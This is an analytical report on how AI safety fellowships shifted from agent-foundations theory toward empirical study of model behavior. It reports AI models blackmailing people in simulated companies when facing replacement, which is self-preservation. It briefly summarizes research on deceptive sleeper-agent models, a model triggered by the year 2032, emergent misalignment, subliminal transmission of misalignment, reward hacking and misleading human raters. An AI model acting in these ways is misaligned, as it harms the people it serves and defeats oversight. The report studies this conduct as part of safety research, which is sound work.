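MATS has never had a separate track for model behavior, so it is harder to date the growth of work on that topic. At least some of it had begun by winter 2022–23, when Hubinger's stream was about deception. Two years later, MATS listed "sophisticated deception" among the capabilities its evaluations track would try to measure, with Hubinger, Owain Evans and Marius Hobbhahn among the mentors.

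Some of this research already concerned the side effects of training. In a paper that MATS lists for summer 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied language models trained on human ratings of their answers. They gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks, and the rate at which people mistook wrong answers for right ones rose by 24% on a reading task and 18% on a programming task. This is model-behavior work, but MATS's published breakdowns have no category that separates it from evaluations or oversight.

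No stream up to winter 2024–25 is known to have had personas, character or emergent misalignment as its stated subject. The nearest case is Janus, who mentored in summer 2023 and had written an influential essay on language models as simulators of many different characters. Emergent misalignment only became a research subject in early 2025, when Jan Betley, Evans and others published their experiments with insecure code. Betley and Evans were both on the mentor list for winter 2026. If their projects continued that work, 2 of the 46 mentors (4%) were working in this area.

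In autumn 2026, at least one stream dealt with emergent misalignment. MATS put it on the Theory track because its mentors, Andrew Saxe and Nischal Mainali, use simplified mathematical models to explain the effect. The winter 2027 list includes the same stream and one by Nathan Lambert called "Character Training". David Africa's stream is a probable third, since Africa has supervised research on personas. That makes three of 56 streams (5%), though only Lambert's has the subject in its title. Including the streams that MATS describes as covering scheming, models secretly loyal to someone, and what AI agents do when left to themselves raises the count for model behavior to six (11%).

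More fellows work on these subjects than the number of streams suggests, because many have mentors who specialize in something else. For example, Edward Turner (not the mentor Alex Turner), Soligo and colleagues studied emergent misalignment with Nanda, an interpretability mentor. They produced the effect in a model with half a billion parameters, while earlier work had used one with 32 billion. Their misaligned models also gave coherent answers 99% of the time, up from 67%. Smaller and more reliable examples make the subject much more practical to study for someone with three months and a limited computing budget.

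Research on character also began before MATS had a stream for it. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published the first open method for character training, the stage at which companies shape the persona of an AI assistant. Sharan Maiya was a MATS alumnus, and the co-authors included Hubinger and Lambert. Sturgeon, Africa and Black, one of them a MATS fellow, used several methods, including character training, to give models the personas of people whose beliefs differ from the modern consensus. They wanted to know whether a model playing Aristotle only says that the Sun orbits the Earth or also represents that claim internally as true.

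By August 2026, a MATS fellow was trying to shape personas from the start of training. Minder (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models followed a written set of principles better and made fewer misaligned choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. The method worked less well when introduced only at the end of this training. A count of stream titles would not show any of this work.

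Nanda's own stream has moved in a similar direction. By 2026, MATS described the stream's approach as choosing whatever method suited the problem, including reading a model's written reasoning. It gave the example of finding out why a model had done something worrying. A fellow in an interpretability stream may now spend the whole program studying model behavior.

Agent foundations fairly clearly shrank before research on emergent misalignment, personas and character grew. In winter 2023–24, about a year before emergent misalignment was discovered, interpretability, evaluations, and oversight and control already accounted for 79% of the research, and MATS had only one agent foundations mentor left. The places that agent foundations lost in 2023 therefore cannot have gone to research on emergent misalignment, and there is no sign that many went to personas or character. Those subjects later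 grew largely within streams that were already empirical. The order is less clear for deception, which was part of the program from the start, because there are no figures for its share.

### When did "Theory" leave the name?

In summer 2022, the program was called the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program, after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which ran it. The call for summer 2023 still used that name. By October 2023, the program had dropped "SERI", and its report on the summer cohort gave the full name as ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. The added "&" slightly changed the meaning, from alignment theory as one subject to alignment and theory as two.

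"Theory" remained in use as part of the program's name for at least two more years. MATS used the full name on its home page in November 2024 and in the March 2025 call for that summer's program. The latest dated use, from November 24, 2025, is outside MATS's own pages, in DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a notice on a mailing list for discrete mathematics.

MATS called itself "MATS Research" in the call for autumn 2026, which closed on June 7, and "The MATS Program" on its home page that summer, without spelling out the acronym in either place. The current full name, Machine Alignment Transparency and Security, omits "Theory". MATS therefore probably dropped the word between late November 2025 and early June 2026, though it may have changed its own pages before the mailing-list notice went out.

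The new name is weak evidence of a turn away from theory. MATS had begun calling its participants fellows, so "Scholars" no longer fitted either. It also introduced a Theory track around the same time, after several cohorts in which it had spread theorists across agency and other categories. Most of the agent foundations mentors had left about two years earlier, while "Theory" was still in the name.

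## Did other fellowships move towards the study of model behavior?

Most of the newer fellowships have included experiments on trained models from the start. Anthropic, OpenAI and Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, have all opened programs since January 2024, and none has named agent foundations as a research area. AI Safety Camp, an online program older than MATS, still had about two agent foundations projects a year in 2024 and 2025 but no clear one in 2026. Its campaigning and policy work grew instead, while its model-behavior work stayed about the same.

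Other fellowships matter because MATS trains only a small share of the field's newcomers. In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation counted more than 20 research fellowships and estimated a total of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows for the year. MATS's summer cohort is about 5 or 6% of that total.

The estimate covers both policy and technical research, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the number of governance and policy fellows in the mid-hundreds. If the two counts cover the same programs, perhaps 1,500 to 2,000 fellows do technical work. The number of individual people is probably lower still, because many researchers do SPAR and then MATS, and anyone who does both in one year is counted twice. Kairos, which runs training programs, and Constellation published the estimate when they announced a residency for organizers, managers and founders. They used it to show how few places such people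 have (about 300 a year) compared with researchers, and did not break the research places down by subject.

### Anthropic and OpenAI started with experiments

Anthropic planned its first fellowship for 10 to 15 people, who would work for six months from March 2025. In its call for applicants, it listed research areas such as adversarial robustness (keeping a model safe when someone tries to trick it), evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and scalable oversight (supervising models on work that people can't easily check). It also gave examples of suitable research, including several papers on model behavior. One was *Sleeper Agents*, in which researchers trained language models to be deceptive and found that the deception survived safety training. Another was about whether a model that learns to cheat on some tasks will also cheat on others. This is close to the question behind emergent misalignment,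 and Anthropic was recruiting for this kind of work before Betley and colleagues published their experiments with insecure code.

The program has since grown much larger. By the call for the cohort starting in January 2027, more than 200 fellows had taken part, and the research period had shrunk to four months. Anthropic said the range of mentors was wider than before and named six areas: scalable oversight, robustness and control, "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them), mechanistic interpretability, security, and model welfare. Judging by the example papers in the first call, however, the program covered all of these except security from the start. Many more places at Anthropic therefore went to the study of model behavior, but it is unclear whether its share of the program grew.

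Agent foundations appears in neither call. Anthropic's mentors pitch projects on "empirical research questions" that fit the company's priorities, and fellows choose a project and help shape it. Applicants don't need experience in machine learning, and past fellows have included mathematicians and physicists. Some people with the training to become theorists are therefore learning to run experiments, though nobody knows how many would otherwise have chosen theory. More than 35% of past fellows went on to work full-time at Anthropic.

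OpenAI's first fellowship came much later and runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. OpenAI (2026) listed its priorities as safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, scalable mitigations, privacy, the oversight of AI agents, and severe misuse, "among others". A theorist could apply under that last phrase, but OpenAI was "especially interested" in empirically grounded work and suggested a paper, benchmark or dataset as the final product. It welcomed applicants from computer science, social science, cybersecurity and several other fields, but did not mention mathematics or philosophy. OpenAI has issued only one call for applications so far, so its priorities cannot yet be compared over time.

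### What a fellow can finish in four months

One team of Anthropic fellows studied "subliminal learning". They had a model that preferred owls write sequences of numbers, then trained another model on those numbers. The second model came to prefer owls too, even though the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Misalignment could pass from one model to another in the same way, even when the data was rigorously filtered.

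The effect appeared only when both models came from the same base model. The numbers more likely carried traces of how one particular network works than a coded message about owls, since a different kind of model should have been able to learn from such a message too. A company that trains a new model on an older model's output therefore can't be sure that inspecting the data will reveal everything the new model will learn.

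Another team of fellows tested 16 leading models in simulated companies, where the models could send emails on their own and had access to sensitive information. In some versions, the model was about to be replaced, and in others its goals conflicted with the company's. Models from several developers responded with harmful behavior, including blackmail, so it's hard to blame the behavior on a mistake in one company's training. Because the fellows designed these situations as stress tests, the results don't show how often models would behave this way in ordinary use.

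Projects like these suit a short program. Fellows can easily recognize the outcome, such as whether a model names owls as its favorite animal. If the first attempt fails, they can change the data or the model and try again the same week. According to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a page for its graduate students, fellows mostly use open-source models and public interfaces, so they don't need to learn a company's internal systems. Anthropic also gives them about $15,000 a month for computing. More than 65% of the program's fellows have published work from it, and in one early cohort more than 80% produced papers.

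Researchers in agent foundations can spend months working out how to state their question precisely. For AI Safety Camp in 2024, Alex Altair proposed to study whether any system that reliably achieves a goal in many environments must have the internal structure of an agent, such as a model of the world and a way of making plans. As Pochinkov (2023) explains in *AISC 2024*, a summary of that year's proposals, the team would have to find the right definitions of "agent" and "plan" before it could prove much. Altair hoped to clarify parts of the problem or prove weaker results. That could be real progress, but a fellow who needs a paper to get a job might reasonably prefer to study model behavior.

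Earlier experiments also give newcomers findings and tools to build on. SPAR's list for spring 2026 includes a project by Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun that starts from the research on blackmail and other misconduct. They wanted to find the internal signs of deception and power-seeking in a model and use them to stop it before it acts. Anthropic fellows released software that traces some of the steps a model takes toward an answer and draws them as a graph. The plan for one 2026 AI Safety Camp project was to have AI agents collect such graphs and search them for recurring patterns.

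Later participants can build on theory too. At the 2025 camp, Matthias Mayer led a project extending Scott Garrabrant's finite factored sets, which MATS scholars had written about in 2023. But a newcomer has to learn the mathematics before contributing, while someone with basic programming skills can start using a released tool almost at once.

### Constellation added strategy and governance mentors

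Constellation had helped run machine learning bootcamps and a month-long program on model internals before it opened the Astra Fellowship. The first round, from January to April 2024, had room for about 20 fellows. In a comment on Constellation's announcement, someone from MATS compared Astra with MATS and named ten of Astra's advisors. Four of them, Buck Shlegeris, Ethan Perez, Evan Hubinger and Owain Evans, mainly supervised technical research and were also mentoring at MATS that winter. The other six worked on governance, forecasting or ethics.

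Readers noticed at the time that agent foundations was missing. One wrote that most of the advisors seemed to work on interpretability or on evaluations and demonstrations, or to share the outlook of Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. This reader named John Wentworth, Garrabrant and Abram Demski as researchers with a different approach, but added that there were very few of them and that they might not be available. Another reader asked for more agent foundations. MATS had only one mentor in the subject that winter, so a newcomer she turned down could not study it at Astra instead.

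The program has since been extended to five months, and its list of mentors has grown. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* names 45 mentors in 2026, 34 (76%) in strategy and governance and 11 (24%) in empirical research. Thirteen of the strategy mentors work at Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety. These figures don't show how many fellows each group takes, and the number of fellows per mentor may differ a lot between the two.

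Five of the 11 empirical mentors are from Redwood Research, which is best known for its work on control. The clearest cases of model-behavior mentors are Evans and Jan Betley, who helped discover emergent misalignment. They make up 18% of the empirical mentors and 4% of the whole list. Applicants to the empirical stream need strong Python skills and must pass a coding test, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*.

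Caspar Oesterheld, also a borderline case at MATS, is probably the mentor closest to agent foundations. Constellation lists him under strategy and governance, where a few fellows can also do independent research. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* suggests topics for them such as preventing concentration of power and helping governments carry out AI strategy. Constellation does not invite projects on the theory of agents in its call, though a fellow might persuade it to support one.

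The company programs and Astra are also closely connected. Three of Astra's empirical mentors take part through the OpenAI or Anthropic fellowships, which Constellation helps to run, and OpenAI's fellows can work in Constellation's building. Because some of the same people choose the projects, the absence of agent foundations from all three programs is weaker evidence of a general trend than it would be if the programs were unrelated.

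### AI Safety Camp kept some agent foundations until 2025

AI Safety Camp began in 2018, according to LessWrong's *AI Safety Camp*. People propose projects, the organizers accept some of them, and the project leads recruit their own teams. The organizers deliberately accept projects that rest on conflicting assumptions, from the view that alignment is fairly easy to the view that it is impossible. This makes the camp a useful comparison with programs built around one company's priorities.

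In 2023, one of AI Safety Camp's 14 teams, led by Jeremy Gillen, worked on the theory of soft optimization, the idea that an agent might be safer if it did not pursue its goal to the limit. The members told the camp they had spent most of their time on the foundations and philosophy of agents. The table counts projects from the next three years by the same rules as for MATS. The counts for model behavior and for campaigning and policy are based on short project summaries, so another reader could easily classify one or two projects differently.

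| Year | Projects | The camp's own heading | Agent foundations (narrow) | Model behavior | Campaigning and policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 29 proposed | 4 under "Agent Foundations" (14%) | 2 (7%) | At least 4 (14%) | At least 3 (10%) |
| 2025 | 32 | 3 under "Agent Foundations" (9%) | 2 (6%) | 3 (9%) | 6 (19%) |
| 2026 | 27 | 4 under formalizing concepts (15%) | 0 | 4 (15%) | 10 (37%) |

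The narrow count for 2024 includes Altair's project and one by Sahil, who goes by one name, on the insides of "mind-like entities in general". It leaves out Paul Bricman's software for detecting agents in raw data, which would be tested mainly by experiment, and Johannes Mayer's attempt to write an intelligent program directly. The four leads wanted between 7 and 12 team members in total. Camp members work about 10 hours a week for 14 weeks, so even 12 would work about as many hours as three or four full-time fellows in a 12-week program.

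AI Safety Camp listed Demski's project on trust for 2025, more than a year before Demski offered a stream on the same subject at MATS. Matthias Mayer's project also counts. Johannes Mayer returned with a similar plan to design intelligence by hand, which again does not count.

The change came in 2026, when the camp grouped four projects under a heading about formalizing important concepts. Their subjects were why current AI systems fail in such uneven ways (Sahil's project), the assumptions behind predictions of human extinction, AI that might evade oversight by changing what it runs on, and security failures in AI agents. All four are about AI systems and their risks, and none is mainly about agents in general. Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's events listing, *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)*, still includes agent foundations among that year's subjects, which is true only under a looser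 definition of the term.

The best case for a higher count is Jobst Heitzig's project on agents that softly maximize human power instead of pursuing a goal of their own. It involves some general theory, but Heitzig wanted a working implementation and looked for people with experience in deep learning. Counting it would make the 2026 figure 1 of 27 (4%). Heitzig led a related project in 2024, which would also have to be counted, raising that year's figure to 3 of 29 (10%). Either way, the camp's count fell by about two projects, and a couple of different proposals the next year could reverse that.

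The number of model-behavior projects at AI Safety Camp hardly changed from 2024 to 2026, so they can't explain the loss. In 2024, the camp had projects on how models drift when they train themselves, how much they know about their own situation, and whether their written reasoning is faithful. In 2025, it had projects on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), cheating to obtain rewards, and giving an AI a virtuous character. In 2026, it had one project each on how models collude in markets, whether collusion spreads from one model to others, which preferences models prioritize, and how to bring out rare dangerous behavior.

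Campaigning and policy grew much more, from 6 projects to 10 in one year. The 2026 projects included a YouTube channel, a campaign for a permanent ban on superintelligence, and a simulated market in permits for computing power. Few of these would have competed with agent foundations for applicants, but they could still compete for places on the list if the organizers can support only a limited number of teams. AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* reports that the camp had a staff of two and 159 participants in 2024, its largest round up to then.

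### How new programs can change the field's mix

The overall share of fellows working on agent foundations can fall even if no existing program changes. Suppose there are two programs with 100 fellows each. In one, 20 fellows work on agent foundations, and in the other nobody does, so the share is 20 of 200, or 10%. If three new programs then open with 200 fellows each, all of whom run experiments, the share drops to 20 of 800, or 2.5%.

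MATS and AI Safety Camp, which began before 2023, each lost agent foundations projects. MATS lost most of its mentors in the subject in 2023, and the camp's decline came about three years later. The newer programs never had any agent foundations projects.

| Program | First round | Known size | Agent foundations, earliest list used here | Agent foundations, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | 2018 | 159 participants in 2024 | 1 of 14 teams (2023) | 0 or 1 of 27 projects (2026) |
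| MATS | Late 2021 | 120 fellows in summer 2026 | 1 of 6 mentors (summer 2022) | 1 of 56 streams (winter 2027) |
| Astra Fellowship | January 2024 | About 20 fellows in the first round | None named | None named |
| Anthropic Fellows | March 2025 | More than 200 fellows in total | None named | None named |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | September 2026 | Not announced | None named | Only one call so far |

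The new programs probably matter more for the field as a whole than the changes at MATS. If MATS's summer 2026 cohort had the same share of fellows in agent foundations as its winter 2022–23 cohort (24%), that would be about 29 fellows. Even if all three of MATS's 2026 cohorts had that many, they would total about 4% of the research fellows expected that year. Programs devoted to theory would add to that total. The overall share would therefore have become small even if MATS had kept its old mix.

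Less is known about the fellowships that are open to many kinds of research but don't publish a stable set of categories. Projects at ERA, a fellowship based in Cambridge, England, have ranged widely. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* includes work on forecasting when AI agents will gain pivotal capabilities and an argument for building wise AI advisors. ERA's *Our Fellows* includes two projects from an earlier cohort, a survey-style project on what experts think about AI safety and another on drills to monitor how far people depend on AI. These examples don't suggest a turn from agent foundations to model behavior, but they are too few to rule one out.

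SPAR is the program most likely to change the result, because it had 137 projects in spring 2026. A project can have several tags (Song and Sun's is tagged alignment, control and interpretability), so adding up the tags would not give each subject's share. If 5% of the projects were in agent foundations, that would be about seven, more than AI Safety Camp listed under that heading in either 2024 or 2025.

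## Where can a newcomer still learn theory, and what kind of theory?

MATS still teaches theory, but most of it now concerns trained neural networks. Of the eight streams on its Theory track for autumn 2026, two study agents in general, three develop mathematical theories of networks, and three are harder to classify. A few smaller programs also train people in agent foundations. These programs may have taken some of the people MATS no longer has room for, but there are few reliable counts of how many places they offer.

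### Eight streams on one track

MATS set up the track for problems that it doubts experiments on today's models can settle. The work includes finding the right way to formalize a question, and fellows should be able to do much of it without close direction.

| Stream | Mentors | Object of study | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust between bounded reasoners | Abram Demski | Idealized agents | Proofs |
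| Multi-agent intelligence | Richard Ngo | Idealized agents | Conceptual arguments |
| Explaining network behavior | Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Trained networks | Mathematics |
| Simplified models of learning | Andrew Saxe, Nischal Mainali | Trained networks | Solvable mathematical models |
| Belief-state geometry | Paul Riechers, Adam Shai | Trained networks | Mathematics and experiments |
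| Conceptual reasoning and acausal interaction | Caspar Oesterheld | Language models, with some decision theory | Mostly experiments |
| AI welfare | Patrick Butlin | Moral status of AI systems | Philosophical arguments, some experiments |
| Provable outputs | Unconfirmed | Proof systems for AI outputs | Proofs, often with an experiment |

### Theories of agents

Demski studies trust because he thinks a safety technique is only as good as the argument that it will work. Experiments can supply part of that argument, but an intelligent agent can break a pattern that held in every earlier test, possibly on purpose. According to his MATS page, he judges applicants by roughly the product of their philosophical and mathematical skill. A strong mathematician with no philosophy may struggle to see which theorems are worth proving. Applicants must be able to read and write proofs, and ideally they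 also know updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation.

Demski also has a more speculative project, in which he tries to guess what advice engineers could draw from a finished theory of trust, so that people can try out the ideas on current models.

In Richard Ngo's stream on multi-agent intelligence, fellows work toward a theory of "coalitional agency", in which an agent can itself be a coalition of smaller agents (MATS, *Richard Ngo*). Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, tries to make vague concepts such as trust, identity and integrity precise enough to build on. Fellows draw on game theory, signaling theory and reinforcement learning (training by reward). The work is more exploratory than Demski's, and a fellow could finish the program having improved a concept without proving a theorem.

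### Theories of trained networks

ARC tries to explain what a network does from its internal structure. This matters most for rare failures, which testing can easily miss. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion. If testers try a million random inputs, the chance that they never see the failure is

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 99.9%

The failure may also become much more common once the model is in use. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testing on inputs from earlier years would not reveal the problem. Hilton's team at ARC has tried several ways to estimate such low probabilities in small language models with one to four layers, and he expects methods that use a model's internals to work better than those that use only its behavior.

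A single artificial neuron illustrates estimation without sampling. Such a neuron often outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. If the inputs follow the standard bell curve, one could estimate the average output by feeding in thousands of random numbers, or calculate it directly as 1/√(2π), about 0.40. ARC wants to estimate such quantities for whole networks without sampling, but exact calculation is hopeless there, so the estimate has to rest on an argument weaker than a proof. George Robinson, formerly of ARC, offers a London stream on these "heuristic arguments". According to MATS's *George Robinson*, fellows can also study no-coincidence principles, roughly the idea that a very unlikely-looking pattern must have an explanation.

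Saxe and Mainali's stream replaces the network with a model simple enough to solve. One starting point is the RL perceptron, which Nishil Patel, Sebastian Lee and colleagues published in 2025, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Stefano Sarao Mannelli*, a page for one of the co-authors. In a basic version, the learner makes T yes-or-no decisions and gets a reward only if all of them match a hidden rule. If θ is the angle between the learner's weights and those of the rule, and the inputs are random, then

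P(reward) = (1 − θ/π)^T

An untrained learner is at a right angle to the rule, so it gets each decision right half the time. With ten decisions, it earns a reward about once in 1,000 attempts. Once the angle has narrowed to 45 degrees, that rises to about once in 18. The formula helps explain why training on rare rewards can seem to make no progress for a long time and then suddenly speed up. The MATS stream extends the model to reward hacking, in which a system gets the reward without doing the intended task. It also studies emergent misalignment and whether fine-tuning can make a model unlearn something.

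Riechers and Shai ask what a network has to represent in order to predict the next word or symbol. Imagine that a hidden process produces the text and moves between a few internal states. The best possible predictor keeps a probability for each state and updates it after every symbol x:

new bⱼ = Σᵢ bᵢ Tᵢⱼ(x) / Σₖ Σᵢ bᵢ Tᵢₖ(x)

Here bᵢ is the current probability of state i, and Tᵢⱼ(x) is the probability that the process emits x and moves from state i to state j. With three states, each set of probabilities is a point in a triangle, and the points that the predictor can reach form a pattern. Riechers and Shai found the same geometry in the internal activity of networks that had learned only to predict the next symbol. According to MATS's *Paul Riechers, Adam Shai*, fellows can use the theory to check how well existing interpretability tools find the features that should be there. They can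 bring either mathematical or engineering skills.

These three streams make different kinds of assumptions from Demski's. A theorem about trust assumes something about how an agent reasons, and it holds for anything that reasons that way. The RL perceptron assumes a particular learner, a particular kind of data and a training rule. Researchers can therefore check its predictions on a real network within days and use a wrong prediction to identify which assumption to change. But much of the work might need redoing if future AI systems learn very differently. A theory of agents would avoid that problem, but only if its assumptions describe some real system.

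### Three streams that are hard to place

Of the three streams, Oesterheld's sounds the most like agent foundations, because its subjects include decision theory and acausal interaction. But its main aim is to make language models better at questions whose answers are hard to check. According to MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, much of the work is creating datasets or testing training methods and measuring whether the models improve. Only a small minority of fellows are likely to work on how AI systems reason about decision theory. Under the rules used for the earlier cohorts, the stream counts as empirical, even though MATS put it on the Theory track.

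Butlin, a philosopher at Eleos AI, studies what it takes to be a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for its own sake. MATS's *Patrick Butlin*, from an earlier cohort, offers both philosophical research on consciousness and desire and experiments on current AI systems. Eleos AI also has a separate empirical stream, which MATS's *Dillon Plunkett* describes as covering topics including models' introspection and preferences, so Butlin's fellows may do mostly philosophy. That would be theory, but not agent foundations, which studies how agents reason and pursue goals.

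The stream on provable outputs is the hardest to classify. The closest published work is *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, by Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, though it is unclear whether any of them mentors the stream. They propose training a model to answer a question and then prove to a separate checking program that the answer is right. For example, a model that reports 3 as the greatest common divisor of 24 and 15 can add that 2 × 24 − 3 × 15 = 3. The checker confirms that 3 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. The equation implies that any number that divides both 24 and 15 also divides 3, so no common divisor can be larger.

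For harder questions, the model and the checker exchange several messages. In a 2026 lecture at MIT, Orr Paradise, a co-author, gave the two main requirements. An honest prover can always convince the checker of a true claim, and any lying prover has at most a small probability δ of convincing it of a false one. Repeating the test independently k times lowers this limit to δᵏ. If δ is one half, 20 repetitions bring it below one in a million.

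Because the guarantee covers every possible liar, it doesn't depend on how anyone built or trained the model. That's an argument for counting the stream as agent foundations, which would raise the total from two of the eight streams to three. But the checker needs a formal definition of a correct answer, and it never has to trust the model. Demski asks about cases where people have no such definition and have to rely on an agent's judgment. The stream fits better under complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve and check.

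The track's streams have also changed over time. In May 2026, while applications were open, MATS listed seven, of which only Demski's, ARC's and Butlin's are also among the eight. Demski's was the only one of the seven in agent foundations. Others covered methods for reverse-engineering networks, mathematical defenses against attacks, and singular learning theory, which studies learning in models where many different settings produce the same behavior. According to MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*, one question for fellows on the singular learning theory stream is how much harmful code the training data must contain before emergent misalignment appears. Some of the streams missing from the eight may have moved to another track. Both versions of the track focused mainly on trained networks, while agent foundations went from one stream of seven to two of eight.

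### Programs built for theory

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, started a paid three-month program called Refine in 2022 to help people develop new conceptual approaches to alignment. It closed Refine after one cohort, before most of MATS's agent foundations mentors left in 2023, so Refine couldn't have taken their fellows.

PIBBSS has lasted much longer. Its name originally stood for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, and it now calls itself Principles of Intelligence. Nora Ammann co-founded it in 2021 and led it until June 2024. It recruits researchers from fields such as biology, physics, law and philosophy and helps them apply their knowledge to AI safety. Shai developed the work on belief-state geometry with its support, and Martín Soto worked there on a version of updateless decision theory.

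Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, gave PIBBSS $25,000 and explained his reasons in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (Kidd, 2024). He thought that people who link theory to experiment and start new research agendas need 12 to 24 months of training, while MATS then offered ten weeks and an optional four-month extension. MATS also chose fellows to suit its mentors rather than for their own ideas. Kidd saw PIBBSS as a place for unusual basic research and worried that it was turning to mainstream interpretability instead.

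The replies from PIBBSS partly confirmed the worry. Ammann had not been entirely happy with the research from the first two years, and had seen many promising theories lead nowhere because nothing forced them to make testable predictions. She wanted 10 to 15% of each cohort to do experimental machine learning, but thought the program might lose something essential if the share rose above 20%. Lucas Teixeira, the research director, went further and preferred research that gets quick feedback from current deep learning systems to the traditional approach in agent foundations, which moves from philosophy to mathematics to engineering. But he did not want his own taste to determine the whole program, and he saw a case for hosting other kinds of theory.

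Adam Scholl objected that Darwin, Carnot and Shannon would hardly have described their work as depending on immediate feedback from the systems of their day. Teixeira answered that Carnot and Shannon surely benefited from the industrial technology around them. The history doesn't settle the argument. Carnot could reason about heat engines in general because steam engines already existed as real examples. The two sides disagree about whether current language models are examples of the agents that worry Demski or are too different to learn much from.

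Specialist programs may still favor experiments over theory. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems can work together, pays for a track at PIBBSS. Its *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* (2025) describes a project from that track in which Aron Vallinder had populations of language models play economic games to find out when norms of cooperation evolve among them. The foundation also spent $34,147 on two MATS scholars. One measured how much power language-model agents gain in benchmark tasks, and the other studied how well models judge their own knowledge. All three projects used experiments to study questions that a theorist of agents might ask.

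Several newer efforts are closer to agent foundations. ILIAD has held conferences in Berkeley on the mathematics of alignment since 2024 and has added fellowships. In *ricraz's Shortform*, Ngo mentions a personal grant to Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one of ILIAD's organizers. Ngo had become more skeptical of conferences in general, but less so of those on agent foundations. Dovetail, Alex Altair's research group, also takes fellows in the subject. There is no reliable figure for the number of places at Refine, Dovetail or ILIAD's fellowships.

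AFFINE, short for Agent Foundations Field Network, began mainly as a way to raise money. After the Machine Intelligence Research Institute closed its agent foundations team, AFFINE applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for funding for several former members, but received only relatively small amounts. The researchers then mostly had to apply for grants individually. Without secure funding, they would have found it hard to take on newcomers.

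### Thirty people learning one theorist's mathematics

The largest known group of newcomers to agent foundations was at SPAR, the part-time program. Lorxus Rapoport led a stream there for about 30 people on reinforcement learning with infra-Bayesian methods, according to MATS's *Lorxus Rapoport*. These methods come from the research agenda of Vanessa Kosoy, who mentored twice at MATS.

Infra-Bayesianism is one response to the problem of embedded agency, since the true description of the world may not be among the hypotheses an agent can consider. A standard Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each complete hypothesis. An infra-Bayesian agent can also use hypotheses that leave some things open. In the simplest case, it has a set C of probability distributions and chooses the policy π with the best worst case:

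max over π of [ min over μ in C of E(u | π, μ) ]

Suppose an agent knows only that an urn contains between 30% and 60% red balls. A bet that pays $10 if the next ball is red is worth between $3 and $6, and the agent uses the lower value, $3. Kosoy's larger aim is to prove how well such agents can learn.

Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* presents this agenda as an alternative to the trial and error of the leading AI companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Long-Term Future Fund supported Kosoy at the time. Newcomers have learned the agenda through temporary places at other programs, first MATS and then SPAR, rather than through a fellowship with a fixed number of places each year.

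The SPAR project had 30 participants, about twice as many as the 14 or so fellows who probably worked on agent foundations at MATS in winter 2022–23. But if they each spent 10 hours a week on it, their combined time was about that of seven or eight full-time fellows. One person led all 30, which leaves little time to check each participant's proofs. Demski, by comparison, meets one-on-one with each fellow for an hour a week and holds a two-hour group meeting.

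### A reversed MATS, or a longer one

*What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* is a 2023 discussion among three people interested in agent foundations about how to strengthen and grow the field. The idea of a "reverse MATS" dates from the same year. Such a program would presumably start from the newcomers instead of the mentors' agendas, for example by finding established researchers to help people who already have an idea or unusual expertise. No program is known to have adopted the name, but PIBBSS comes fairly close to the idea, since it recruits people for their knowledge of other fields.

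MATS has since addressed part of Kidd's complaint about length. In August 2026, it opened applications for a Residency that supports researchers for 6 to 24 months. The extra time would suit theorists, but MATS's examples are overseeing systems too capable for people to review, building evaluations and safety cases, and making groups of AI agents safe. A theorist of agents might fit under the last of these, though MATS doesn't mention agent foundations.

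### Did theory move, shrink or change its subject?

The evidence is strongest for a shift in the subject of theory, from agents toward neural networks. None of the 17 mentors announced for winter 2022–23 clearly worked on the mathematics of neural networks, while at least four worked on agent foundations. By autumn 2026, the Theory track had three streams on networks and two on agents. PIBBSS moved in a similar direction from about 2023, and its leaders publicly explained why. A newcomer with a degree in mathematics or physics can therefore still do theory, but is more likely to study how networks learn than to work on agent foundations.

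Neural network theorists also have more places to go outside the training programs. In February 2026, *Research Fellow* (I-Chun, 2026) advertised a postdoctoral post with Saxe on deep learning theory and AI safety, including emergent misalignment and unlearning. A student can prepare for such a post in an ordinary physics or mathematics department. Infra-Bayesianism is much harder to learn without help from one of the few people who work on it.

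Some teaching of agent foundations moved to smaller programs. ILIAD, Dovetail and AFFINE all appeared after MATS had lost most of its mentors in the subject, and the agent foundations stream at SPAR was larger than any MATS is known to have had. PIBBSS is a weaker example because it began in 2021, while MATS still had these mentors. Adding up participants across programs would double-count people such as Rapoport, who was a fellow at both PIBBSS and MATS before leading the SPAR stream.

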